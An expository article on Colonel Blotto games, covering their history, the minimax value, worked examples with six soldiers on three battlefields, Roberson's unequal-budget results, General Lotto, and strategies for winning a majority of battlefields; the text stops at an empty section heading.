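# Colonel Blotto games: optimal allocation across battlefields and whether evolution reaches it

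## What is a Colonel Blotto game?

A Colonel Blotto game is a contest between two players who each divide a limited resource among several battlefields. They choose simultaneously, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it. The resource is traditionally soldiers, but it could also be money or working hours. Soldiers sent to one battlefield are unavailable at the others, and whether they were well placed depends on how the opponent divided their own.

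Each player has a budget, and an allocation is one way to divide all of it among the n battlefields. In the classic game, leftover resources are worth nothing, so players spend everything. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) calls this use-it-or-lose-it. When both players send the same amount to a battlefield, they split its value.

There are two common ways to keep score. A player can count battlefields won, with half a point for a tie, and then the two scores always add up to n. Or a player can take battlefields won minus battlefields lost, with 0 for a tie, and then the scores add up to 0. The second score is twice the first minus n, so a plan that does better on one does better on the other. Either way the game is constant-sum: the payoffs always have the same total, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The tie rule matters here. If a tie gave neither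 side anything, the total would shrink whenever two equal forces met. *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* (2024) notes that key papers on the game assume a constant sum at ties. (A player who cares only about taking more than half of the battlefields has a different aim, and in general a different game.)

### Origins and uses

The French mathematician Émile Borel posed the problem in 1921. He and Jean Ville solved the case of equal budgets and three battlefields in 1938, according to Dziubiński (2025), *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*. Most later authors cite the military version in Gross and Wagner (1950), *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game*, which came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force. In this version, Blotto and an unnamed enemy attack a set of hills of different value "simultaneously and in full force".

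Colonel Blotto is older than that memorandum, although *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) credits it with his name. *Colonel Richard's Game* (Grometstein and Shoham, 1989) traces him to a 1949 paper by the statistician John Tukey and, before that, to a British puzzle book of 1933. In the puzzle, Blotto has four units to send against four mountain fortresses, which three hostile units hold in an unknown arrangement. The military setting suited the main early funders of game theory research, which were American military agencies, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994).

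Elections are the most familiar civilian case. In a US presidential campaign, the states are the battlefields, and each candidate divides a limited supply of advertising, speeches and rallies among them. Kovenock and Roberson use this example, but it fits the classic rules only loosely. A candidate needs a combination of states that wins the Electoral College rather than as many states as possible, and can outspend a rival in Ohio and still lose there.

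Benkő, Parti and Biczók (2026), in *Cybercrime and Prevention*, apply the game to social engineering, meaning attacks that trick people instead of breaking software. The battlefields are types of social engineering, and the defender divides prevention effort among them. They use cybercrime data to score how attractive targets are to an offender, based on value, the effort needed to compromise them, visibility and accessibility. One of their two models treats a whole country as the defender, with Hungary, Finland and the United States as cases; the other treats a single organisation as the defender, with five cases. They criticise existing awareness training because it often follows generic global trends, which in Blotto terms means choosing an allocation without looking at the battlefields.

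### Strategies, equilibrium and value

A small game is enough to introduce the standard concepts. Blotto has three soldiers, the enemy has two, and there are two battlefields. A pure strategy is one way of dividing a player's soldiers between the battlefields, so Blotto has four pure strategies and the enemy has three. The entries below are Blotto's payoffs, calculated as battlefields won minus battlefields lost. The enemy's payoffs are the negatives of these.

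| Blotto / enemy | (2,0) | (1,1) | (0,2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,2) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0,3) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A best reply is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the opponent's strategy. Suppose the enemy learns that Blotto will play (2,1). The enemy's best reply is (0,2), which holds Blotto to 0. If Blotto expects (0,2), he can get 1 by playing (1,2). The enemy's best reply to that is (2,0), against which Blotto does better by returning to (2,1), and the cycle repeats.

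It stops once both players randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over allocations. If Blotto tosses a fair coin to choose between (2,1) and (1,2), his expected payoff is 1/2 against (2,0), 1/2 against (0,2) and 1 against (1,1). This guarantees him an expected payoff of at least 1/2, while no single allocation guarantees him more than 0. If the enemy tosses a fair coin to choose between (2,0) and (0,2), each of Blotto's four allocations earns exactly 1/2 on average. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

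The number 1/2 is the value of this game. Write U(p, q) for Blotto's expected payoff when he plays the mixed strategy p and the enemy plays q. Von Neumann's minimax theorem states that in a two-player constant-sum game with finitely many strategies

max over p of min over q of U(p, q) = min over q of max over p of U(p, q).

The left side is the most that Blotto can guarantee himself, whatever the enemy does, and the right side is the least to which the enemy can hold him. By the theorem, the two are equal, and this number is called the value. A strategy that guarantees a player the value is an optimal strategy. Blotto's coin toss and the enemy's are both optimal. In these games the optimal strategies are exactly the equilibrium strategies, and Dziubiński points out that they are interchangeable, meaning that any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy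 for the other. A player can therefore look for an optimal strategy without guessing which one the opponent has picked.

An optimal strategy protects Blotto against a clever opponent, but it may not win the most against a poor one. If the enemy always played (2,0), Blotto would win 1 every time with (3,0) or (2,1), but only half that on average with the coin toss.

### Six soldiers each, three battlefields

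From here on, the example is a game in which each player divides six soldiers among three battlefields. The payoff is again battlefields won minus battlefields lost. The players are in identical positions, so neither can guarantee more than the other, and the value of the game is 0.

A player can divide six soldiers among three battlefields in 28 ways, but many of these differ only in order. If the player chooses only the amounts and assigns them to battlefields at random, there are seven choices, called allocation types: (6,0,0), (5,1,0), (4,2,0), (4,1,1), (3,3,0), (3,2,1) and (2,2,2).

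When two types meet, the first player's expected payoff is found by comparing each of their three amounts with each of the second player's. Each comparison scores +1 if the first player wins, −1 if they lose and 0 if they tie, and the total of the nine scores is divided by 3. The total is divided by 3 because, in random order, each amount meets each of the rival's three amounts with probability 1/3. The expected payoff is the same if only one player shuffles their amounts.

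Take (3,3,0) against (2,2,2). Both threes beat all the twos, which makes six wins, and the zero loses three times. The total is 3 and the payoff is 1. (Order makes no difference here, since (3,3,0) always takes two battlefields and gives up one.)

With (4,1,1) against (3,3,0), the order does matter. The 4 beats both threes and the zero, for three wins. Each 1 loses to both threes and beats the zero, for a net of −1, so the two 1s contribute −2. The total is 1 and the payoff is 1/3. This payoff is the average of two possible outcomes. With probability 1/3, the 4 lands on the empty battlefield, where one soldier would have been enough, and (4,1,1) loses the other two. Otherwise, the 4 beats a 3, one of the single soldiers wins the empty battlefield, and (4,1,1) wins two to one.

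Finally, (2,2,2) against (4,1,1) gives up the battlefield with the 4 and wins the other two, for a payoff of 1. Here are all the payoffs, for the row type against the column type:

| | (6,0,0) | (5,1,0) | (4,2,0) | (4,1,1) | (3,3,0) | (3,2,1) | (2,2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6,0,0) | 0 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 | −1 |
| (5,1,0) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |
| (4,2,0) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
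| (4,1,1) | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | −1 |
| (3,3,0) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| (3,2,1) | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| (2,2,2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Concentrating soldiers on two battlefields, (3,3,0), beats spreading them evenly, (2,2,2). But (3,3,0) loses to (4,1,1), which in turn loses to (2,2,2). As in rock-paper-scissors, the best choice among the three depends on the opponent's.

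A player who also keeps the order fixed does even worse. An opponent who knows the exact allocation can abandon the battlefield with the largest force and outnumber each of the other two by one soldier. If the largest force is m, this takes (6 − m) + 2 soldiers, and the opponent always has enough because m is at least 2. Each of the 28 allocations therefore loses by 1 to an opponent who knows it in advance.

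Players therefore randomise, but they need the right probabilities. A mixture that plays each of the three types in the cycle with probability 1/3 can still be exploited, because (3,3,0) earns 2/9 on average against it. If the probabilities are instead 1/7 for (2,2,2), 3/7 for (3,3,0) and 3/7 for (4,1,1), no type in the table earns more than 0, so the mixture is optimal. Always playing the type (4,2,0) is also optimal, because its row has no negative entry.

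### From one player's odds to a population's shares

So far, a mixed strategy has meant one player randomising with a coin or a die. John Nash gave a second, "mass-action" interpretation in his 1950 doctoral thesis and never published it elsewhere. Kuhn and colleagues describe it at length. It replaces each player with a large population whose members are repeatedly drawn at random to play. They need not be rational or know the structure of the game; they only gather experience of how well the various pure strategies do. They don't have to randomise either. If 3/7 of the population always plays (3,3,0), a randomly drawn opponent plays (3,3,0) with probability 3/7, and facing that opponent is formally identical to facing a mixed strategy. Both sides have the same budget in the six-soldier game, so one population can supply both players.

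Nash argued that people with such experience would end up using only the strategies with the highest payoffs, so the population's shares must form an equilibrium. But he assumed that each strategy's frequency was stable, so his argument shows where a population can settle without showing that it will. Reinhard Selten, speaking at the same seminar for himself and the biologist Peter Hammerstein, attached a similar condition to a result about genes. He said that natural selection with mutation leads to a Nash equilibrium "if it converges at all". John Harsanyi gave a reason to doubt convergence. He called mixed equilibria "potentially unstable" because a player at one has infinitely many other best replies.

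The running example has this feature. In a population with shares of 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, five of the seven types earn exactly 0, so a member can switch among those five without losing anything. If the share of (2,2,2) drifts up from 1/7 to 2/7 and the other two fall to 5/14 each, players of (3,3,0) earn 1/6 on average and players of (4,1,1) lose 1/6. If successful strategies spread, through imitation or offspring, (3,3,0) becomes more common. That raises the payoff of (4,1,1), and the spread of (4,1,1) later helps (2,2,2). The shares could return to 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, or they could keep cycling around that point.

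## What do optimal strategies look like?

In the six-soldier game, the 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 mixture is optimal, and so is always playing (4,2,0) in random order. These strategies look very different but work for the same reason, which is easiest to see in the continuous version, where players can divide their budgets as finely as they like. It is simplest to count payoffs there as battlefields won, so the value with equal budgets is n/2.

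### Equal budgets

Suppose both players have a budget of X. An even split sends the fair share, X/n, to each battlefield. Now suppose the enemy's amount on each battlefield is uniform between 0 and 2X/n, meaning that every amount up to twice the fair share is equally likely. If Blotto sends x to a battlefield, and x is no more than 2X/n, then he wins it with probability

x ÷ (2X/n) = nx/(2X).

Blotto's expected number of wins is the sum of these probabilities over all the battlefields. Since his amounts add up to X, the sum is

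n(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/(2X) = nX/(2X) = n/2.

How Blotto divides his budget makes no difference unless he sends more than 2X/n to a battlefield. That amount already wins for certain, so the excess adds nothing and he ends up with less than n/2. The enemy therefore holds Blotto to at most n/2. Blotto can do the same to the enemy, so a strategy of this kind is optimal.

A mixed strategy's marginal distribution, or marginal, on a battlefield is the distribution of the amount it sends there. The calculation used only the enemy's marginals, so it did not matter how the enemy's amounts on different battlefields depended on each other.

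An unpredictable strategy can still be beaten. Suppose there are three battlefields and the enemy is equally likely to choose any division of its soldiers. Small amounts are then more common than large ones, and a fraction x of Blotto's budget wins a battlefield with probability 2x − x². The first few soldiers on a battlefield raise this probability more than later ones do, so Blotto should spread his out. An even split wins each battlefield with probability 5/9, or 5/3 battlefields on average, compared with the 3/2 he would average by using the enemy's strategy.

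Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, explain where the uniform distribution comes from. They compare each battlefield to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays their bid but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Soldiers sent to a lost battlefield are like a losing bid, because they could have fought elsewhere. Let λ be the value of one more soldier to a player, and F(x) the probability that the rival sends less than x. On each battlefield, the player chooses x to maximise F(x) − λx. Players only randomise over a range of amounts if all those amounts do equally well, so F must rise at the constant rate λ throughout the range, which makes the distribution uniform. With equal budgets, λ is n/(2X).

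### Making the amounts add up

A player must draw amounts that follow these marginals and always add up to the budget, X. Drawing each amount independently doesn't guarantee that total. With three battlefields, independent draws between 0 and 2X/3 can add up to anything from 0 to 2X. The player therefore needs a joint distribution, which is a rule for drawing all the amounts together, that meets both conditions.

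This is easy if the number of battlefields is even. The player puts them in pairs, gives each pair 2X/n, and splits that at a uniformly random point. Three battlefields take more ingenuity. Borel and Ville had the first solution, and Gross and Wagner gave a geometric construction that also works for larger numbers:

1. Draw an equilateral triangle of height X, with one side for each battlefield. For any point inside it, the distances to the three sides add up to X, so every point represents an allocation.
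2. Draw the largest circle that fits inside the triangle. Its diameter is 2X/3. Build a hemisphere on it, like a dome.
3. Pick a point on the dome at random, with equal areas equally likely, and drop it straight down onto the triangle.
4. Send each battlefield an amount equal to the distance from this point to its side.

The marginals are uniform because parallel slices of a sphere with equal thickness have equal surface area, a fact that goes back to Archimedes. The distance from the dropped point to any side is therefore equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2X/3. For n > 3 battlefields, a regular polygon with n sides replaces the triangle.

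The allocations from this method fill a whole disk. Weinstein, in *Two Notes on the Blotto Game*, found a simpler solution with one-dimensional support, meaning that its allocations lie along lines or curves instead. Here is one recipe of that type. Draw t uniformly between 0 and X/3, and assign the amounts

t, X/3 + t and 2X/3 − 2t

to the battlefields in random order. They always add up to X. The first amount covers the lower half of the range from 0 to 2X/3, the second covers the upper half and the third covers all of it, so a battlefield that receives one of the three at random gets a uniform amount. If the budget is 6 and t is 0.5, the player sends 0.5, 2.5 and 3.

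The two methods are both optimal, but they produce different sets of allocations. The second method never produces the even split, which is the centre of the disk, but it can come arbitrarily close to (2X/3, X/3, 0), which lies well outside the disk. Schwartz, Loiseau and Sastry, in *The Heterogeneous Colonel Blotto Game*, describe "a plethora of equilibria" in the joint distributions, all with the same marginals and payoffs. With three or more battlefields of equal value, optimal play therefore fixes how often a player sends each amount to a battlefield, but leaves a lot of freedom in how to combine the amounts.

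### Unequal budgets

Gross and Wagner also solved the game for unequal budgets, but only with two battlefields. Paarporn and Marden note that this remained the state of the art for over fifty years, until the economist Brian Roberson solved the game for three or more battlefields in 2006.

Let W be the weaker side's budget, S the stronger side's and r the ratio W/S. Roberson's main result covers 2/n < r ≤ 1. As before, the stronger side sends each battlefield an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 2S/n. The weaker side sends nothing to a given battlefield with probability 1 − r, and otherwise draws from the same distribution. It gives up some battlefields so that it can compete evenly on the others. On average it wins a fraction r/2 of the battlefields.

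With three battlefields and budgets of 12 and 15, r is 0.8 and the upper limit on each battlefield is 2 × 15/3 = 10. The weaker side leaves each battlefield empty with probability 0.2 and otherwise sends an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. It never leaves two empty, because all 12 soldiers would then go to the third, exceeding the limit. So it abandons exactly one battlefield 60% of the time and contests all three the other 40%.

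Neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Against the stronger side's strategy, each of the weaker side's soldiers adds 1/10 of a battlefield, so its 12 soldiers win 1.2 battlefields on average, or 40% of the three. If the stronger side sends x soldiers to a battlefield, where x is positive and no more than 10, it wins there with probability 0.2 + 0.08x. Over three battlefields and 15 soldiers, this adds up to 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 battlefields, the remaining 60%. An extra soldier is worth slightly more to the weaker side (0.1 of a battlefield) than to the stronger side (0.08).

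The solution changes when r falls to 2/n, because the weaker side's whole budget is then no larger than the limit of 2S/n. Below that ratio, it cannot send the larger amounts that the formula requires. For ratios between 1/(n − 1) and 2/n, it leaves each battlefield empty with probability 1 − 2/n and otherwise sends a uniform amount between 0 and its entire budget. It then wins a fraction

2/n − 2/(n²r)

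of the battlefields. With three battlefields and budgets of 7.5 and 15, this is 2/9, or about 22%.

Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, corrected two errors in the original paper. A ratio of exactly 2/n belongs to the second case, and in that case the stronger side's marginals need not be unique, although the payoffs are. If the ratio is below 1/n, the stronger side can win every battlefield by sending more than the weaker side's whole budget to each one.

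### The General Lotto game

Optimal strategies are hard to find mostly because the amounts must always add up to the budget. In the General Lotto game, a player's total only has to equal the budget on average, so the player can draw the amount for each battlefield separately and doesn't need to find a joint distribution. As Paarporn and Marden point out, this game has an exact solution for any budgets, which makes it a popular starting point for more complicated models.

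In the General Lotto game, a player has to meet the budget only on average, which seems odd for an army but makes sense in some settings. Kovenock and Roberson mention an interpretation with a continuum of battlefields, where the constraint applies to the average amount per battlefield. The game has also become a standard model of politicians who compete by promising benefits to voters, where the budget limits only the average benefit across the electorate.

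When the weaker side's budget divided by the stronger side's is above 2/n, where n is the number of battlefields, the Blotto and General Lotto games have the same marginals and the same payoffs. Below 2/n, they differ. With three battlefields and budgets of 7.5 and 15, the weaker side wins an average of 25% of the battlefields in the General Lotto game and 22% in the Blotto game. In the General Lotto game, it sometimes sends as many as 10 soldiers to one battlefield, which is more than its whole budget, and compensates by sending fewer at other times.

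### Whole soldiers

The General Lotto game also helps solve the discrete game, where soldiers come in whole numbers. Hart (2008), in *Discrete Colonel Blotto and General Lotto Games*, used it to find optimal strategies for every discrete Blotto game with equal budgets, including one with seven soldiers and three battlefields that Borel considered in 1921. The method has three steps, which the six-soldier game can illustrate.

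First, suppose the players choose only allocation types, as in the table of seven types. Hart called this the Colonel Lotto game. It has the same value as the Blotto game, and its optimal strategies are also optimal in the Blotto game.

Second, we can treat each type as a probability distribution over the number of soldiers sent to a given battlefield. The type (4,2,0) gives 4, 2 or 0 soldiers, each with probability 1/3, and (4,1,1) gives 4 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. The average is always 2. The discrete General Lotto game drops the types and allows any distribution over whole numbers with an average of 2. This includes distributions that no player could produce with six soldiers, such as 10 soldiers with probability 1/5 and none otherwise.

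Third, solve the General Lotto game and check which solutions are feasible, meaning that a player can produce them by mixing real allocations. Any feasible solution is optimal in the Blotto game. (When neither side has a feasible solution to use, the method gives no answer, and this becomes a problem with unequal budgets.)

If the fair share is a whole number m, the uniform distribution on the even numbers from 0 to 2m is optimal, and so is the uniform distribution on the odd numbers from 1 to 2m − 1. Any mixture of the two is also optimal. With six soldiers and three battlefields, m is 2, so the even numbers are 0, 2 and 4, and the odd numbers are 1 and 3.

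Playing (4,2,0) in random order gives exactly the uniform distribution on the even numbers 0, 2 and 4. No strategy uses only odd numbers, since three odd numbers can't add up to six, but a strategy can combine odd and even numbers. For example, a player can choose (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7, each in random order. A given battlefield then receives 0, 2 or 4 with probability 1/7 each, and 1 or 3 with probability 2/7 each. This puts a weight of 3/7 on the even distribution and 4/7 on the uniform distribution on 1 and 3.

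Both strategies are optimal, as the payoff table showed. The scores below explain why by giving the probability that a single amount wins the battlefield against each strategy, minus the probability that it loses.

| Soldiers sent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against (4,2,0) in random order | −2/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
| Against the 1/7, 3/7, 3/7 mixture | −6/7 | −3/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 6/7 | 1 | 1 |

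In the first row, each soldier up to the fifth adds 1/3, and sending x ≤ 5 soldiers scores (x − 2)/3. Over three battlefields with six soldiers, these scores add up to (6 − 6)/3 = 0, so every type with no amount above 5 scores 0 against (4,2,0). The only other type is (6,0,0). Its sixth soldier adds nothing, so it scores 1 − 2/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, and (4,2,0) scores 1/3 against it.

In the second row, each of the first four soldiers on a battlefield adds 3/7. Any type with no amount above 4 scores 0. The type (5,1,0) scores 1 − 3/7 − 6/7 = −2/7, and (6,0,0) scores 1 − 6/7 − 6/7 = −5/7. On average, (5,1,0) therefore loses to the mixture, although it ties with (4,2,0).

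These straight lines are the discrete counterpart of the continuous result, but the strategies themselves may not carry over. (4,2,0) is safe only because soldiers are indivisible, so beating a 2 takes at least 3. If soldiers were divisible, an opponent could send 2.1, 2.1 and 1.8 against it in random order. The two larger amounts would each win with probability 2/3 and the smallest with probability 1/3, so the opponent would win 5/3 battlefields out of three on average.

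### How many optimal strategies are there?

Another simple solution to the six-soldier game is to play (4,1,1), (3,3,0) and (3,2,1) with probability 1/3 each. This puts a weight of 2/3 on odd numbers, which is the maximum because six soldiers split across three battlefields give at most two odd amounts.

Every optimal mixture of types in this game is a weighted average of three strategies:

- (4,2,0) every time
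- (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) with probabilities 1/7, 3/7 and 3/7
- (4,1,1), (3,3,0) and (3,2,1) with probability 1/3 each

No other strategies are optimal. The types (5,1,0) and (6,0,0) both lose to the second strategy, so no optimal mixture uses them. Each of the other five types appears in at least one of the three listed strategies. Every optimal mixture must therefore score exactly 0 against all five, because a type that loses to an optimal mixture can't be part of an optimal strategy. The only mixtures that satisfy these equations are averages of the three. There are infinitely many such averages, so a population has infinitely many optimal states, which will matter for whether it stays at any one of them.

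There are still more optimal strategies, because a player doesn't have to use every order of an allocation. Instead of using all six orders of (4,2,0), a player could choose among (4,2,0), (0,4,2) and (2,0,4) with probability 1/3 each. The marginals are the same, so this is optimal too.

Suppose the number of battlefields is even and divides the number of soldiers. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski prove in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game* that every allocation that sends no battlefield more than twice the fair share then appears in some equilibrium strategy. In the constant-sum game, an allocation that exceeds this limit never appears in an equilibrium strategy.

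Their proof swaps amounts between allocations. With eight soldiers and four battlefields, the fair share is 2 and the limit is 4. One optimal strategy divides the battlefields into two pairs and gives each pair four soldiers, which it splits at random so that the first battlefield of the pair is equally likely to get any number from 0 to 4. This strategy never uses (4,3,1,0), because the first pair would get seven soldiers. But it uses (4,0,1,3) and (1,3,4,0) with equal probability. If the two allocations exchange their amounts for the second and fourth battlefields, they become (4,3,1,0) and (1,0,4,3). Both still use eight soldiers, and each battlefield receives the same amounts with the same probabilities as before. The new strategy is therefore optimal, and it includes (4,3,1,0). The same exchange works for any allocation within the limit.

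The six-soldier game has an odd number of battlefields, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but the conclusion still holds. Twice the fair share is 4 soldiers. The types that put no more than 4 on any battlefield are (4,2,0), (4,1,1), (3,3,0), (3,2,1) and (2,2,2), and each appears in at least one optimal strategy. These types account for 19 of the 28 ordered allocations. The other two types, (5,1,0) and (6,0,0), don't appear in any optimal strategy.

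In a larger game with 120 soldiers and six battlefields, there are about 235 million possible allocations, and roughly 64 million of them send no battlefield more than 40 soldiers. Each of those 64 million appears in some optimal strategy, so an observer who sees a player choose one can't tell from that alone whether the player is doing anything wrong. Yet a player can play optimally with only 41 allocations, by drawing a number k from 0 to 40 and sending k soldiers to each of three battlefields and 40 − k to each of the other three.

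Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski looked for ways to narrow down the 64 million. One standard method is to discard weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, but this removes none of them. Varying the value of a tie does remove some. If a tie is worth slightly less than half a battlefield, (3,3,0) does better than (4,2,0) against an opponent who always plays (4,2,0), because it ties less often. With an even number of battlefields, the only equilibrium strategies that survive small changes to the tie value in either direction have marginals that are uniform over all the whole numbers from 0 to twice the fair share.

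The six-soldier game also has strategies with these marginals. One plays (2,2,2) with probability 1/10, and (3,3,0), (4,1,1) and (4,2,0) with probability 3/10 each. Uniform marginals don't determine a unique strategy, since some probability can move from (2,2,2), (3,3,0) and (4,1,1) to (3,2,1) and (4,2,0) without changing the marginals. The two authors turned to simulated learning for a more precise prediction.

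### Whole soldiers and unequal budgets

Hart's method solved every discrete game with equal budgets but only some with unequal budgets, where the two were close in size. Dziubiński extended the solution in 2025 to most of the remaining games. In some of these, the solutions of the General Lotto game aren't feasible, so Dziubiński solved a constrained version of that game. The strategies for many battlefields combine solutions for groups of two to five battlefields.

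As an example, suppose the stronger side has 100 soldiers and there are ten battlefields, so its fair share is 10.

| Weaker side's soldiers | Status |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Trivial: the stronger side sends 10 everywhere and wins every battlefield |
| 10 | Solved by Dziubiński |
| 11 to 17 | Open |
| 18 to 99 | Solved by Dziubiński |
| 100 | Solved by Hart |

With at least three battlefields, the open range lies strictly between ⌊S/n⌋ and 2(⌈S/n⌉ − 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Six small games with three battlefields are also unsolved: 7 soldiers against 5, 13 against 9 or 11, and 19 against 13, 15 or 17.

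"Open" here means that nobody has a general formula for the value and the optimal strategies, though a computer can solve any particular game of moderate size. The continuous game does have general formulas. For example, with divisible budgets of 100 and 15 and ten battlefields, Roberson's second formula applies, and the weaker side wins about 6.7% of the battlefields.

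## What changes when the aim is to win most of the battlefields?

The optimal strategies described so far maximise the expected number of battlefields won, which is called the number objective. An election candidate instead wants to maximise the probability of winning more than half of the battlefields, or more than half of their total value if their values differ. This is called the majority objective.

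*From Battlefields to Elections* (Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues) illustrates the difference with the US Electoral College, where 270 of the 538 votes win the presidency. A campaign plan that gets 270 votes half the time and 290 the other half averages 280 votes and always wins. A plan that gets 260 votes 90% of the time and 460 the other 10% also averages 280, but it loses 90% of the time.

### Three equal battlefields

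With three battlefields of equal value, and equal budgets that both players spend in full, the two objectives give the same game. Neither player can win all three, or win two and tie the third, because that would take more soldiers than the opponent has. So either one player wins two to one, or they draw, with one win each and a tie or with three ties.

Let d be the number of battlefields a player wins minus the number they lose, which can only be 1, 0 or −1. If a coin toss settles each tie, the player's probability of winning a majority is (1 + d)/2. In the six-soldier game, (4,1,1) has an average d of 1/3 against (3,3,0), so it wins a majority with probability 2/3. The average d and the probability of winning a majority always rise together, so every optimal strategy of that game is optimal for both objectives.

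Equal budgets matter here because a player with more soldiers can sometimes win all three battlefields, and the third win adds to the number of battlefields won but isn't needed for a majority.

### Five equal battlefields

With five battlefields, even equally matched players can win more battlefields than they need. Suppose each player has ten soldiers and Blotto splits his evenly, (2,2,2,2,2). The enemy has two plans. Under each plan, he tosses a coin to choose between two types of allocation, then assigns the amounts to the battlefields in random order.

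| Enemy's plan | If heads | Blotto's result | If tails | Blotto's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (7,3,0,0,0) | wins 3–2 | (4,3,1,1,1) | wins 3–2 |
| Second | (4,3,3,0,0) | loses 2–3 | (7,1,1,1,0) | wins 4–1 |

Blotto averages three battlefields against either plan. But he always wins a majority against the first, and only half the time against the second.

The two plans have identical marginals. Each uses the same ten amounts (three 0s, three 1s, two 3s, a 4 and a 7), so a given battlefield is equally likely to receive any of the ten. The plans differ only in which amounts appear together, which doesn't affect the expected number of wins. But a majority requires three wins in the same game, and the probabilities of winning each battlefield don't determine how often that happens.

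This is why uniform marginals no longer guarantee safety. Suppose each player has 15 divisible soldiers, and the enemy plays as follows:

- It sends 6 soldiers to one pair of battlefields, splitting them at a uniformly random point.
- It sends s, 3 + s and 6 − 2s to the other three, with s drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 3.
- It assigns all five amounts in random order.

Each battlefield then receives a uniform amount between 0 and 6, so the strategy is optimal for maximizing the expected number of battlefields won. Blotto replies by sending 5 soldiers to each of three battlefields and none to the other two. He wins each contested battlefield with probability 5/6, so he averages 2.5 wins, exactly half of the five. But he wins all three, and so a majority, 55% of the time. This is more than half because he sometimes loses two of the three in the same game, which denies him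 a majority just as losing one would.

### What is known beyond three battlefields

With whole soldiers, von Neumann's theorem guarantees that the majority game has a value and optimal strategies. With divisible soldiers, this needs a separate proof, because a tiny change in an allocation can break a tie and reverse the result. *Competition for a Majority* (Barelli, Govindan and Wilson, 2013) gives a proof that covers unequal budgets and battlefields of unequal value. The only earlier result for majority rule, by Duggan, assumed equal budgets and battlefields of equal value.

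Barelli and his co-authors chose a tie rule under which a player can avoid an unfavourable tie by shifting a tiny part of the budget. Under this rule, the game has an equilibrium. The game's value is the same under any other tie rule, although the players may then only be able to guarantee payoffs arbitrarily close to that value. When all battlefields have equal weight, there is also an equilibrium in which the overall contest never ends in a tie.

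These theorems don't describe the strategies, and there still appears to be no general formula for optimal majority play with more than three battlefields. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games* (Bichler and Ghosh, 2026) gives an algorithm that finds nearly optimal strategies for any budgets and any battlefield values that the players share, but only when the players aim to maximize the total value they win.

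Szentes and Rosenthal (2003) constructed symmetric equilibria for related auctions of three objects between two identical bidders, including one in which a bidder needs at least two objects and gains nothing from winning just one. A companion paper, *Beyond chopsticks* (Szentes and Rosenthal, 2003), studied auctions in which each bidder wants some fixed fraction of the objects above one half. This aim resembles winning a majority of battlefields in Blotto, but losing bidders in a first-price auction pay nothing, whereas soldiers sent to a lost battlefield are still used up.

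Computer scientists have looked for strategies that reach a target total value. A strategy is (u, p)-maxmin if it wins battlefields worth at least u in total with probability at least p, whatever the opponent does. For a US presidential candidate, u is 270 electoral votes and the aim is to make p as large as possible.

Behnezhad and colleagues show that with a target, even finding a best reply to a known mixed strategy is NP-hard, meaning that no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Under the number objective, a player can find a best reply by adding up the gains on separate battlefields. Their proof considers an enemy who chooses at random from a known list of allocations. Each allocation leaves some battlefields empty and puts more soldiers than Blotto's whole budget on each of the others. If Blotto needs only one win, he should send single soldiers to battlefields chosen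 so that as many of the enemy's allocations as possible leave at least one of them empty. This is the maximum coverage problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

They therefore settle for approximations. If some strategy reaches a total value of u with probability p, their algorithm for divisible budgets finds one that reaches at least u/8 with probability at least p/8. This guarantee is weak for an election, because an eighth of the 270 electoral votes needed to win is only about 34. The bound is for the worst case, so the strategy may do better. For divisible budgets, they have an exact algorithm only when the player must be certain of reaching the total.

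A later paper, *Optimal Strategies of Blotto Games* (Behnezhad, Blum and colleagues, 2019), gets much closer to the best possible result by limiting the player to a small, fixed number of allocations. In one of its examples, Blotto has four soldiers, the enemy has six and wins ties, and the battlefields are worth 5, 5, 5 and 10. Blotto wants to win battlefields worth at least 10 in total. He sends all four soldiers to the last battlefield with probability 2/5, and plays (1,1,2,0), (1,2,1,0) and (2,1,1,0) with probability 1/5 each.

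To stop the first allocation, the enemy must put four soldiers on the last battlefield. The remaining two can stop only one of the other three allocations, so Blotto still succeeds with probability at least 2/5. If the enemy puts fewer than four soldiers there, the first allocation alone gives Blotto a 2/5 chance of success. Choosing among the four allocations with equal probability would guarantee him a chance of no more than 1/4.

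### Battles fought one after another

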